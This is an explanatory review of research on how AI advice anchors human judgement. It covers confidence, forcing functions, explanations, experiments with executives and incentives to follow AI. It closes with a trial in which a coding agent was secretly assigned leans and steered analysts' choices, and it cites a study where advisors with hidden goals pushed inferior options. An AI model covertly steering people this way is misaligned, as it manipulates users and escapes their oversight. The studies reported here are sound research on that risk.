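A recommendation can make people less sure of an answer even when they keep it. Soleimanof and Neufeld, of Ivey Business School, measured confidence in a 440-person experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the procedure. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player, then predicted how much that player had given in return and rated their confidence. Next they saw an estimate labeled as coming from AI, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. The researchers, not an AI, had set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction.

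People were less confident after the advice, and those who rejected it lost the most confidence. Suppose the planning team sees the system's forecast of 140,000, keeps its own forecast of 100,000 and becomes less sure of it. The team's weight of advice is zero, but it may now build a smaller production line or postpone the launch. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from having to reconsider.

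Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This is a sensible way to use advice, because these people moved mainly when their own answer was likely to be wrong. Among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, confidence made less difference to whether they moved.

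### Answering first and delaying the advice

Yocco's remedy for prefilled fields is to ask people for their own answer first. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, which required people either to answer first, to wait for the AI's suggestion or to ask to see it. The designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

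Later experiments with medical professionals offer some support. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made diagnoses without AI, with AI advice alongside the clinical information, or with AI advice after their own first diagnosis. They performed best when the advice came after their first diagnosis.

People are still influenced by AI advice when they give their own answer first. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) assessed cases independently and with AI advice, and their average weight of advice was 0.51. In a statistical model of their final answers, the coefficient was 0.57 for their own assessment and 0.41 for the AI's. Under time pressure, the coefficients were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. A team that writes down its own forecast before seeing the AI's may therefore lose some of the benefit if it has to settle the final figure in a hurry.

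The results from 2021 don't carry over to every task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the effect of biased AI recommendations. The designs helped least among people who dislike effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites evidence that forcing designs can make people defer to AI more.

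Answering first can also reduce accuracy when the AI is better than the person. The planning team is typically off by 20,000 units and its system by 10,000, with unrelated errors. Giving the system's forecast a weight of 0.8 minimizes the typical error, at about 8,900 units. If writing down its own number first made the team cling to it and lowered that weight to 0.4, the error would rise to about 12,600. The credit-rating experiments suggest that such clinging is a real risk, but because every participant answered first, the experiments can't show whether answering first caused it.

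Giving a team facts early may help even when it is better to delay a recommendation. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), online teams worked on a new product decision, and each member had part of the necessary information. Teams made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of the discussion rather than the second. A company might therefore show its planning team the sales history at the start and the system's forecast only after the team has made its own, though no experiment covered here tested that combination.

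### Adding explanations

Companies often ask vendors for systems that explain their recommendations, expecting the explanations to help people notice bad ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by adding a short rationale to half of the recommended portfolios. The recommendations moved final portfolios by 41% of the distance between the recommendations with a rationale and 32% without one. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the rationale made people more resistant to the recommendations.

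*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations for a model that combines several kinds of input. The model was right 75% of the time. The researchers counted how often participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice:

| What participants saw | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 61.8% |
| Plus a separate recommendation for each kind of input | 63.1% |
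| Plus explanations | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 66.9% |

Participants improved because they followed the advice more often, and they became no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups. Explanations that only increase agreement are helpful when the AI is usually right, but would be harmful if it were usually wrong.

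According to *AI Watchdog*, five experiments with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports consistent results from two experiments, one in which 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions most. Partial explanations, meant to make people do some of the thinking themselves, worked less well but were better than none. Explanations would probably help less with strategic choices, because a five-year market forecast can't be checked as quickly as a path or a spelling.

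AI advice can also reduce anchoring on a number from another source. Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, asked 390 people in two online experiments to estimate fair market prices for used cars. Some of the offers included the seller's asking price, which served as a high anchor. Explanations of how a car's features affected its price didn't reduce the anchor's effect by themselves, but an AI evaluation of whether the asking price was fair did, with or without the explanations. The benefit to participants would depend on the accuracy of the AI's evaluation.

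### Warnings and the case against

The anchoring effects that Mussweiler and colleagues reviewed persisted even when people knew about the bias. A warning about the advisor may work better, because it indicates how far to trust the advice. Vicente and Matute tested such warnings in three experiments with medical scenarios in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. In the first, they told participants either the AI's accuracy rate or its risk of error. The two can be equivalent (for example, "right 80% of the time" and "wrong 20% of the time"), but emphasizing the risk of error did more to protect participants from the AI's bias.

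Asking people why a number might be wrong targets selective recall by making them list facts that don't fit the anchor. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that considering the opposite reduced anchoring when car experts valued a used car. A planning team could similarly list reasons why demand might fall short of 140,000 before agreeing on a forecast.

There is less evidence on whether this works for AI recommendations. In a review of earlier research, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. It adds that people tend to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much interruption can overload them and make their work worse. The extra effort is probably practical for a team that makes one large investment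 decision a year, but probably not for someone who checks 200 price recommendations a day.

### Stakes, expertise, groups and repeated use

Participants in these experiments had little money at stake. The pension experiment paid a bonus of at most 30,000 won, or roughly $20, and sellers in the price game earned 50 pence for every 100 units of profit. Larger rewards might make people more careful, but paying for accuracy hasn't removed the influence of AI. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no AI advice and no financial stake declined to judge 35% of the time. With AI advice, they declined 1% of the time. Adding a financial stake raised this only to 7%, although it also made participants more likely to override the advice. Executives might likewise be less willing to postpone a decision once a system has offered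 an answer, but their jobs and reputations may depend on being right, and small payments can't reproduce that pressure.

Most participants were students or people from online panels, with little experience of the decisions involved. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring when online workers labeled ambiguous text with suggestions from a language model, and notes that these workers may be more susceptible than domain experts. The pathologists' weight of 0.51 shows that experts are susceptible too. But a pathologist sees many similar cases, while an executive may acquire only a few companies in a career. Experiments with executives are therefore better evidence of how expertise affects anchoring in strategic decisions.

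Boards and management teams also talk before they choose, whereas nearly all the participants in these experiments decided alone. Discussion might expose a weak recommendation if one member has information the system lacks. It might also give the system's figure more weight if every member has already seen it. The three firms in Rebholz and colleagues' games were rivals who couldn't talk, so their behavior doesn't show which effect discussion would have inside a company.

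Even the credit-rating experiments lasted only about two months, and some experiments gave participants no way to learn whether the AI deserved trust. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which tested how people update their beliefs after an AI recommendation, gave participants no feedback, so it couldn't test whether they would learn how reliable the AI or their own judgment was. Lee and colleagues' participants saw only their overall performance at the end of each session.

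Long use may also change the estimates people make before they see any advice. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, participants' own ratings moved closer to the AI's as they rated more companies within a session. When they also saw the previous year's rating, their own ratings moved further from the AI's instead. The weight of advice doesn't measure this change. Suppose a planner who would once have forecast 100,000 units now starts at 120,000 after a year of seeing the system's forecasts. If the system shows 140,000 and the planner settles on 130,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0.75 if measured from the original 100,000.

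## Experiments with managers, executives and entrepreneurs

Managers have made business decisions before, so they could be harder to sway than the students and online workers in most laboratory experiments. But they could also be more willing to follow AI, because if they reject a recommendation and turn out to be wrong, they have to explain why they rejected it. Researchers have tested experienced people on investments, forecasts, strategies and the screening of new ventures, and have studied how managers treat staff who override AI.

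### Investing in research and development

In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) ran a vignette experiment, in which people read a description of a business situation and say what they would do. They asked 150 senior executives to judge an investment in research and development, with advice from either an AI-based system or people. The executives responded more favorably to the AI's advice and also judged the resulting decision to be better.

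Keding and Meissner found two reasons for this. Executives trusted the AI more, and they assumed that a decision made with AI had followed a more structured process. That assumption could also make a board slower to reconsider an investment when early results disappoint.

The experiment shows that the source of advice matters, but not how much the advice changed decisions. Suppose 80% of executives fund a project when an AI recommends it and 60% when a consultant does. If 60% would have funded it without advice, the consultant had no effect and the AI raised the share by 20 percentage points. If only 30% would have funded it, the consultant raised the share by 30 points and the AI by 50. Distinguishing these cases requires a group that gets no advice, or one whose advisor recommends against the project.

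Keding and Meissner call the executives' response overreliance. That term is accurate only if the AI deserved no more trust than the human advisors, which the experiment couldn't test because the investment was imaginary and had no outcome. The experiment also took place before the release of ChatGPT. Executives who have since used chatbots may trust AI advice more than these executives did, or less.

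### Forecasting a share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia, so their forecasts could be checked against the actual price. Participants looked at a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT, which had no live market data, without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone submitted a revised forecast.

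| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked with peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | up $5.11 | down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | worse | better |
| Forecasts that included decimals | more common | less common |

The two groups' forecasts moved $7.31 apart. No group revised its forecasts without consulting ChatGPT or peers, so the experiment can't show how much of this gap came from each. Participants might also have changed their forecasts just from looking at the chart again.

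ChatGPT's answers were probably biased upward. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' forecasts extrapolate past trends, although returns on individual stocks tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. A summary of a talk at Princeton (2026) describes attempts to reduce this optimism. Asking for forecasts across a range of possible returns instead of a single figure makes people less optimistic, but it did not have this effect on the models. Pointing a model to that research also made little difference.

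Nvidia's share price had risen steeply before the experiment, so a model that extends trends would have forecast further gains. Executives who followed the forecast may have anchored on it, or they may have reasonably trusted a tool whose bias they didn't know about. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's detailed answers impressed executives, and that the fear of looking naive made the peer groups more cautious. The experiment compared only two conditions, so it can't test these explanations separately.

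The accuracy result depends on a single price. If both groups' first forecasts had averaged $135, their revised forecasts would have averaged $140.11 and $132.80. The table shows how far each average would be from two possible prices a month later.

| Price a month later | Error before | Error after ChatGPT | Error after peer discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | $10.00 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $145 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

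At a price of $125, the peer discussions look helpful and ChatGPT looks harmful, while at $145 the reverse is true. Recruiting 3,000 executives instead of 300 wouldn't fix this, because all their forecasts would still be judged against the same price. Researchers would need forecasts for many stocks over many months, including some stocks that had recently fallen.

The measure of overconfidence is also indirect. Parra-Moyano and colleagues counted forecasts with decimals, reasoning that someone who writes $141.37 instead of $140 is claiming more precision. But if ChatGPT gave prices with decimals, participants may have copied them, and the decimals would then show how closely people followed the AI rather than how sure they were. A more direct test would be to ask participants for a range that should contain the price 90% of the time, then count how often the price fell outside it.

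The article recommends combining AI with discussion, for example by having a team debate the AI's assessment. No group in the experiment did both, so this advice is untested. Debate might correct an overly optimistic forecast, but the team might also start from that forecast and stay close to it.

### Developing a strategy

*Beyond Black Boxes*, an article in *Strategy Science*, reports an experiment that measured how AI affects both the strategies people propose and how strongly they believe in them. In December 2024, 976 managers from an online panel each planned a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. On average, they were 40 years old and had four years of managerial experience.

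Participants first watched a three-minute video about treating a strategy as a theory of why the venture would create value. They wrote a theory of at least 250 words, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then revised the theory and gave both ratings again.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups for the revision. One group worked alone, another could consult GPT-4o in a chat window, and the third used a purpose-built system that also ran on GPT-4o, in a window that looked the same. In this system, one AI assistant routed each request either to an assistant that generated theories or to one that explained and coached. Two human experts scored every theory from before and after the revision, without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much more or less each outcome changed than in the group without AI.

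| Outcome | GPT-4o | Purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' own estimate of success (percentage points) | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| Managers' confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Quality rated by experts (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of success (percentage points) | +6.2 | −0.9 |

GPT-4o improved the theories and raised the experts' estimates of success more than the managers' own, though its effect on the managers' estimates falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The purpose-built system made managers more optimistic, but the experts saw no improvement. Its small negative effects on the experts' ratings could be due to chance.

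Most of the increase in optimism was not due to AI, since managers who worked alone also raised their estimates of success, by 5.2 points. Without that group, the purpose-built system would have appeared to raise estimates by about 8 points instead of 3. The Nvidia experiment lacked this kind of comparison. Managers were also optimistic before they had any help, giving their startups a 63% chance of success on average.

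Quality is hard to measure here because nobody built the startups. Two language models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also scored the theories, but their scores often differed from the experts'. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was about 0.10 for exact scores and 0.23 for scores sorted into thirds. The models' scores showed a small improvement with GPT-4o but no clear improvement with the purpose-built system.

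*Beyond Black Boxes* also examines managers with at least ten years in management and managers with PhDs. The next table compares using the purpose-built system with using no AI.

| Outcome | All 976 managers | 184 with long experience | 113 with PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate of success (percentage points) | +3.3 | +4.0 | +8.4 |
| Own confidence (1 to 7) | +0.23 | +0.39 | −0.06 |
| Quality rated by experts (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.42 | +0.16 |

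Experienced managers' confidence rose by more than in the full sample. The article concludes that they did not become overconfident, and the rise may have been justified, since their theories had improved. The article also describes confidence gains among managers with PhDs. Their estimates of success rose sharply, but their confidence ratings did not, and the experts saw no clear improvement in quality. When managers with PhDs used GPT-4o instead, they raised their own estimates by 4.7 points, while the experts raised theirs by 15.9.

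Small groups like these can produce striking results by chance. The article reports eight outcomes for each of the two AI systems in both groups, which makes 32 comparisons between using AI and not using it. Even if AI had no effect, one or two of them would probably pass the usual 5% threshold. The quality improvement among experienced managers only just passed it, with a p-value of 0.046, so it should be confirmed in another experiment before a company uses it to decide who gets which system.

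The chat records may explain the differences. Of the managers with PhDs who used the purpose-built system, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. They were also more likely to hand over the whole task. Experienced managers more often asked the system to evaluate or refine their ideas. But managers chose how to use the AI, so these records can't show that asking for criticism leads to better strategies.

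The experiment measured the effect of having access to AI, not anchoring. It grouped managers who pasted in the AI's theory with those who used the AI to find a flaw in an existing theory. To detect anchoring, researchers could randomly steer the AI toward one of two business models, such as selling software to restaurants or reselling their surplus food, and count how many revised theories adopted each. The results also apply only to GPT-4o. Companies now have much stronger models, which might improve strategies more but might also make weak strategies sound more convincing.

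### Screening and advising new ventures

Investors and prize committees often reject most applications before examining them closely, so a recommendation at this stage influences which ones are discussed at all. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied this kind of screening with MIT Solve, a program that supports social and environmental innovations. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

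*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators on 48 innovations. One group worked without AI, a second saw an AI's recommendations, and a third saw both the recommendations and the AI's written reasons for them. The reasons made evaluators rely more on the recommendations instead of strengthening their own judgment. Lane and Boussioux attribute this partly to the mental effort of screening quickly.

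Evaluators with AI assistance were also more likely to reject an innovation, especially on criteria that required personal judgment, according to a conference version of the study (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024). The AI's written reasons influenced these judgments among evaluators at every level of expertise. A Harvard summary of the research recommends using AI as a sounding board for subjective criteria, but evaluators may find this hard because the AI's reasons were persuasive on those same criteria.

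The comparison between the two AI groups shows that the reasons themselves increased reliance. This evidence is clearer than that from the pension experiment, where the effect of adding a rationale could have been due to chance. But reasons can contain useful information, so greater reliance on the AI is not necessarily anchoring. For example, an evaluator might reject a medical device after learning from the AI's reasons that it lacks a necessary approval.

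Researchers could separate the effect of information from that of persuasive writing by attaching equally fluent reasons to some recommendations they know are wrong. If the reasons increased acceptance of wrong recommendations as much as right ones, evaluators would be responding more to the writing than to the facts. This test works only for criteria with a known answer, such as whether an application is complete, and not for criteria such as how inspiring an idea is.

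Relying on AI to assess ventures may also be sensible. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared language models with entrepreneurs at a startup accelerator and with investors who judged a startup competition. The models generated and evaluated business plans about as well as these people did. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that adding human judgment to the AI's predictions made them less accurate. In that tournament, people who moved only partway toward the AI's predictions would have done worse than people who copied them.

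A screening program may struggle to find out whether its own AI deserves such trust. If the AI wrongly rejects a promising water filter and the evaluators agree, the program never funds the filter and has no results to compare with the prediction. If the AI wrongly approves a weak project, the evaluators can see it fail. Over several years, the program could learn a lot about wrong approvals and almost nothing about wrong rejections. Funding a few rejected projects chosen at random would provide the missing results, at some cost.

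Otis and colleagues ran a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, which Csaszar and colleagues cite as research on AI mentoring for small businesses. Comparing owners who have an AI mentor with owners who don't can show whether having one affects sales or profits. But if an owner cuts prices after the mentor suggests it, the change in sales doesn't show whether the suggestion anchored the owner. Sales could rise by luck even if the owner gave the suggestion too much weight, or fall by bad luck even if the owner used it sensibly.

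### The incentive to comply

People may follow a recommendation they disagree with because overriding it could cost them money. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the business schools ESMT Berlin and Frankfurt School, tested this in a laboratory experiment described in a press release on ResponseSource. Decision-makers saw an AI recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgment. Managers, who could see all, one or none of the recommendations, then paid the decision-makers a bonus.

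Managers paid less to decision-makers who overrode the AI, even when the override led to a better result. Gaskell adds in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that managers were especially likely to penalize overrides that ended badly. According to Workplace Journal (2025), fear of these penalties led people to rely on the AI's recommendations.

The size of the penalty determines how sure people must be before an override is worth the risk. Suppose a planner must choose between two launch plans, one of which is right, and expects these bonuses:

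| | Plan turns out right | Plan turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | $100 | $60 |
| Overrode the AI | $90 | $20 |

Let *p* be the probability, in the planner's own judgment, that the AI is wrong and the other plan is right. The expected bonuses are:

following = 100(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 100 − 40*p*

overriding = 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 70*p*

Overriding pays more only when *p* is greater than 80/110, or about 73%. A planner who is 65% sure that the AI is wrong expects $74 from following it and $65.50 from overriding it, so the company gets the plan that its planner considers worse. If the manager's payments depended only on whether the plan was right, the threshold would be 50%.

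The recommendation changed this planner's decision but not the planner's beliefs, so the planner hasn't anchored. Flip rates and adherence rates still count such decisions, so they can be high even when nobody finds the AI persuasive. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a similar effect, in which a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it carries a penalty.

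A company could separate real changes of mind from compliance by collecting each forecast twice, first privately and then officially. The manager never sees the private forecast, and the planner earns a bonus on it only for accuracy. Suppose a planner starts at 100,000 units, sees the system's figure of 140,000, and then forecasts 112,000 privately and 138,000 officially. The weight of advice is 0.3 in private and 0.95 officially. The private weight measures how far the system changed the planner's mind, and most of the difference between the two is probably compliance.

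Managers who penalize overrides can be reasonable to do so, because they often don't know what the employee knew and many overrides are mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied judges who could override an algorithm when deciding on bail. Of these judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. But a penalty for every override would also discourage the other 10%. A company that can identify the people who override well should treat them differently.

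Being watched can also make people follow AI less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorize images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback could help them win a contract extension. Workers followed the AI less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance fell as a result. An executive whose company values independent judgment might feel pressure to avoid relying on AI in order to look skilled, but also to follow it in order to avoid blame.

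Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch ran an online experiment on why managers use advice from people and algorithms. In *Managerial advice-taking*, they conclude that sharing responsibility matters more to managers than making an accurate decision. Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) studied the practice of presenting AI tools as employees. According to BCG's Kropp, people working with such tools felt able to shift accountability to the AI (Fortune, 2026).

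People can also use a recommendation to justify a decision they already wanted to make. In UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, the accounting professor Kerry Humphreys notes that algorithms meant to reduce bias in employee ratings depend on people's willingness to follow their advice. A manager might follow it only when it supports a rating they already had in mind. Agreement would then be weak evidence of the algorithm's influence, because the manager would have given the same rating without it.

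Companies can change these incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested incentive schemes with 180 people and found that dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI and improved performance. Static incentives led some participants to pursue the reward even when that meant making worse decisions. According to Gaskell, Kremer and colleagues recommend that managers assess the reasoning behind an override as well as its result. In the planner's case, this could mean recording the reason for the override before anyone knows how the launch went.

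### Which experiments identify anchoring

All four main experiments with managers and evaluators compared randomly assigned groups, but the groups differed in ways other than the content of the advice.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Keding and Meissner | Advice from AI or from people | Effect of the advice's source |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | ChatGPT or peer discussion | Difference between two kinds of consultation |
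| *Beyond Black Boxes* | No AI, GPT-4o or a purpose-built system | Effect of access to each system |
| Lane and Boussioux | No AI, recommendations, or recommendations with reasons | Effects of recommendations and of written reasons |

These comparisons don't isolate anchoring, because they don't separate a justified response to the advice from an excessive one. The screening experiment comes closest to measuring the influence of a specific recommendation. Evaluators with and without AI judged the same 48 innovations, so researchers can compare their decisions on each one. For example, if 30% of unaided evaluators reject an innovation and 50% do so after seeing the AI recommend rejection, the recommendation raised the rejection rate by 20 percentage points, though some or all of that increase could be sensible use of good advice.

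Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright concludes that explicit recommendations influence decisions independently of the algorithm's predictions. If a recommendation only restates a prediction the judge already has, new information can't explain its effect. The recommendation might instead reduce the judge's fear of blame, because a judge who follows it can point to it if the person released commits another crime.

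An experiment with executives could test both explanations by randomly varying which of two defensible options the AI recommends and whether the executives' superiors can see the recommendation. Varying the recommendation would show how much it moves choices, as the pension experiment did for employees and a later trial did for professional analysts. If the effect shrank when superiors couldn't see the recommendation, concern about blame would explain part of it. Telling some executives that a coin flip had picked the option would help separate anchoring from trust in the AI, as with the planning teams.

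## A trial that randomly assigned what the AI favored

A trial that Herdagdelen and colleagues reported in October 2026 isolated the effect of what the AI recommended, which the main experiments with managers did not. Fifty professional analysts used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory program for farmers, then recommended whether to expand or end it. On each of five decisions with more than one defensible option, a coin flip determined which option the agent favored.

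### The task and the hidden leans

The program belonged to a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, about 40% of members had enrolled voluntarily. The board wanted to extend the program if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

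The analysts had to make four decisions before they could estimate the program's effect. They could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare how productivity had changed over time on enrolled and other farms, a method called difference-in-differences, or compare productivity levels and adjust for other differences between the farms. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the full membership. They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

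All these options are defensible, but each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. For example, if the program persuades farmers to buy more fertilizer, yield per hectare may rise while yield per dollar spent falls.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting. Its hidden instructions told it to treat each assigned lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached the relevant decision, and make the strongest case the data supported. They forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavorable results, and allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned leans, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none of them suspected it.

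All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for estimating an intervention's effects. About 65% had a graduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

### Measuring influence without a right answer

The usual test for over-reliance counts how often people accept wrong recommendations, so it doesn't work when both options are defensible. The trial instead randomly assigned whether each analyst's agent favored yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, which made the two groups of analysts alike on average. If their choices differed by more than chance would explain, what the agent favored caused the difference.

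The flip rate, which is the gap between the two groups in the share choosing a given option, also has a useful interpretation. Suppose a share *s* of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent favored, a share *f* would follow the agent either way, and a share *d* would always do the opposite. Everyone else would choose yield per unit of cost regardless. Then:

share choosing yield per hectare when the agent favors it = *s* + *f*

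share choosing yield per hectare when the agent favors cost = *s* + *d*

flip rate = (*s* + *f*) − (*s* + *d*) = *f* − *d*

The flip rate is therefore the share of followers minus the share of contrarians. Across the four analytical decisions, it was 72 percentage points. If there were no contrarians, the agent's lean determined 72% of the choices, and the other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favored. Half of that 28% would match the lean by chance, and adding this 14% to the 72% gives the 86% agreement that Herdagdelen and colleagues found.

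The trial had no right answer to compare choices against, so it couldn't test whether the agent made them worse. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that could test for harm, because one of the four options in each scenario was designed to be the best. The 233 participants rated options for everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI advisor. Advisors with a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still called those advisors helpful.

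### How often the analysts followed

The agent strongly influenced all four analytical decisions. The flip rates in this table are approximate because they come from rounded agreement rates and assume that each lean went to half the analysts.

| Decision | Agreement with the agent's lean | Approximate flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting of farms | 90% | 80 points |
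| Method of comparison | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms to cover | 81% | 62 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined flip rate is 60 to 83 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the AI's influence. But with only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups such as veterans and newcomers.

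In 38 cases, analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They later switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 53 percentage points. Some analysts switched even when the agent agreed, so attributing every switch after a disagreement to the agent would overstate its influence.

One of these analysts spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then asked Claude Code to carry it out. The agent wrote the code but argued for different choices on two decisions, and the analyst accepted them. The analysts in the 38 cases had at least begun to form a view, so the agent's influence wasn't limited to people with no opinion. But these cases make up less than a fifth of all analytical decisions, and the estimate for them is less certain than the overall flip rate.

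### How intermediate choices settle the outcome

What the agent favored had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Among analysts whose agent favored rolling out the program, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% of those whose agent favored ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which is not significant at the usual 5% level. They also tested whether the agent's position led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, and found an effect of 23 points (p = 0.110). With only about 25 analysts in each group, neither result rules out a sizable effect.

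This direct test also misses most of the ways the agent could influence the recommendation. By the time analysts chose a policy, they had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, and the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each analytical decision has one option that adds 2 percentage points to the estimate, and the estimate is 0% if an analyst picks none of them. Two such options bring it to 4%, so an analyst who applies a threshold of 3.5% recommends a rollout after picking two or more. Suppose also that analysts pick an option 86% of the time when the agent favors it and 14% of the time when it doesn't, independently for each decision. If the agent favors the higher estimate every time, the share recommending a rollout is:

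1 − 0.14⁴ − 4 × 0.86 × 0.14³ = 0.99

The same calculation for other leans gives:

| Agent's leans on the four analytical decisions | Share recommending a rollout |
|---|---|
| All toward a higher estimate | 99% |
| All toward a lower estimate | 10% |
| Set by separate coin flips | 69% |

Suppose another coin flip decides whether the agent leans toward a rollout or toward ending the program when analysts make their recommendation, and analysts ignore this lean. Both groups of agents have the same mix of earlier leans, so 69% of analysts recommend a rollout in each group. The direct test shows no effect, even though an agent could move the rollout share from 10% to 99% through consistent leans in the earlier decisions.

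The trial's results fit this pattern. Using only the four analytical leans, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted whether analysts would recommend a rollout or discontinuation 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis was exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to it in advance. With at most 50 recommendations to predict, the improvement amounts to about ten correct predictions, so it needs confirming in another trial. But coin flips determined the leans, so analysts' own preferences can't explain why the leans predicted their recommendations.

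Human researchers' beliefs can also influence results through the choices they make during an analysis. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis of work by many teams that used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Teams opposed to immigration tended to measure the number of immigrants already in a country, include fewer countries and rely on a single survey question. Teams in favor tended to measure new arrivals, include more countries and combine several questions. These choices helped move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions.

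A company whose managers make the final decision may therefore have less control than it expects. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. A manager might leave the weighting of farms to the agent as a technical detail, even though the weighting can determine whether the program survives.

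### What the analysts said afterward

After the task, the analysts explained in a survey why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They couldn't look back at their conversations with the agent. Most remembered their decisions accurately. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

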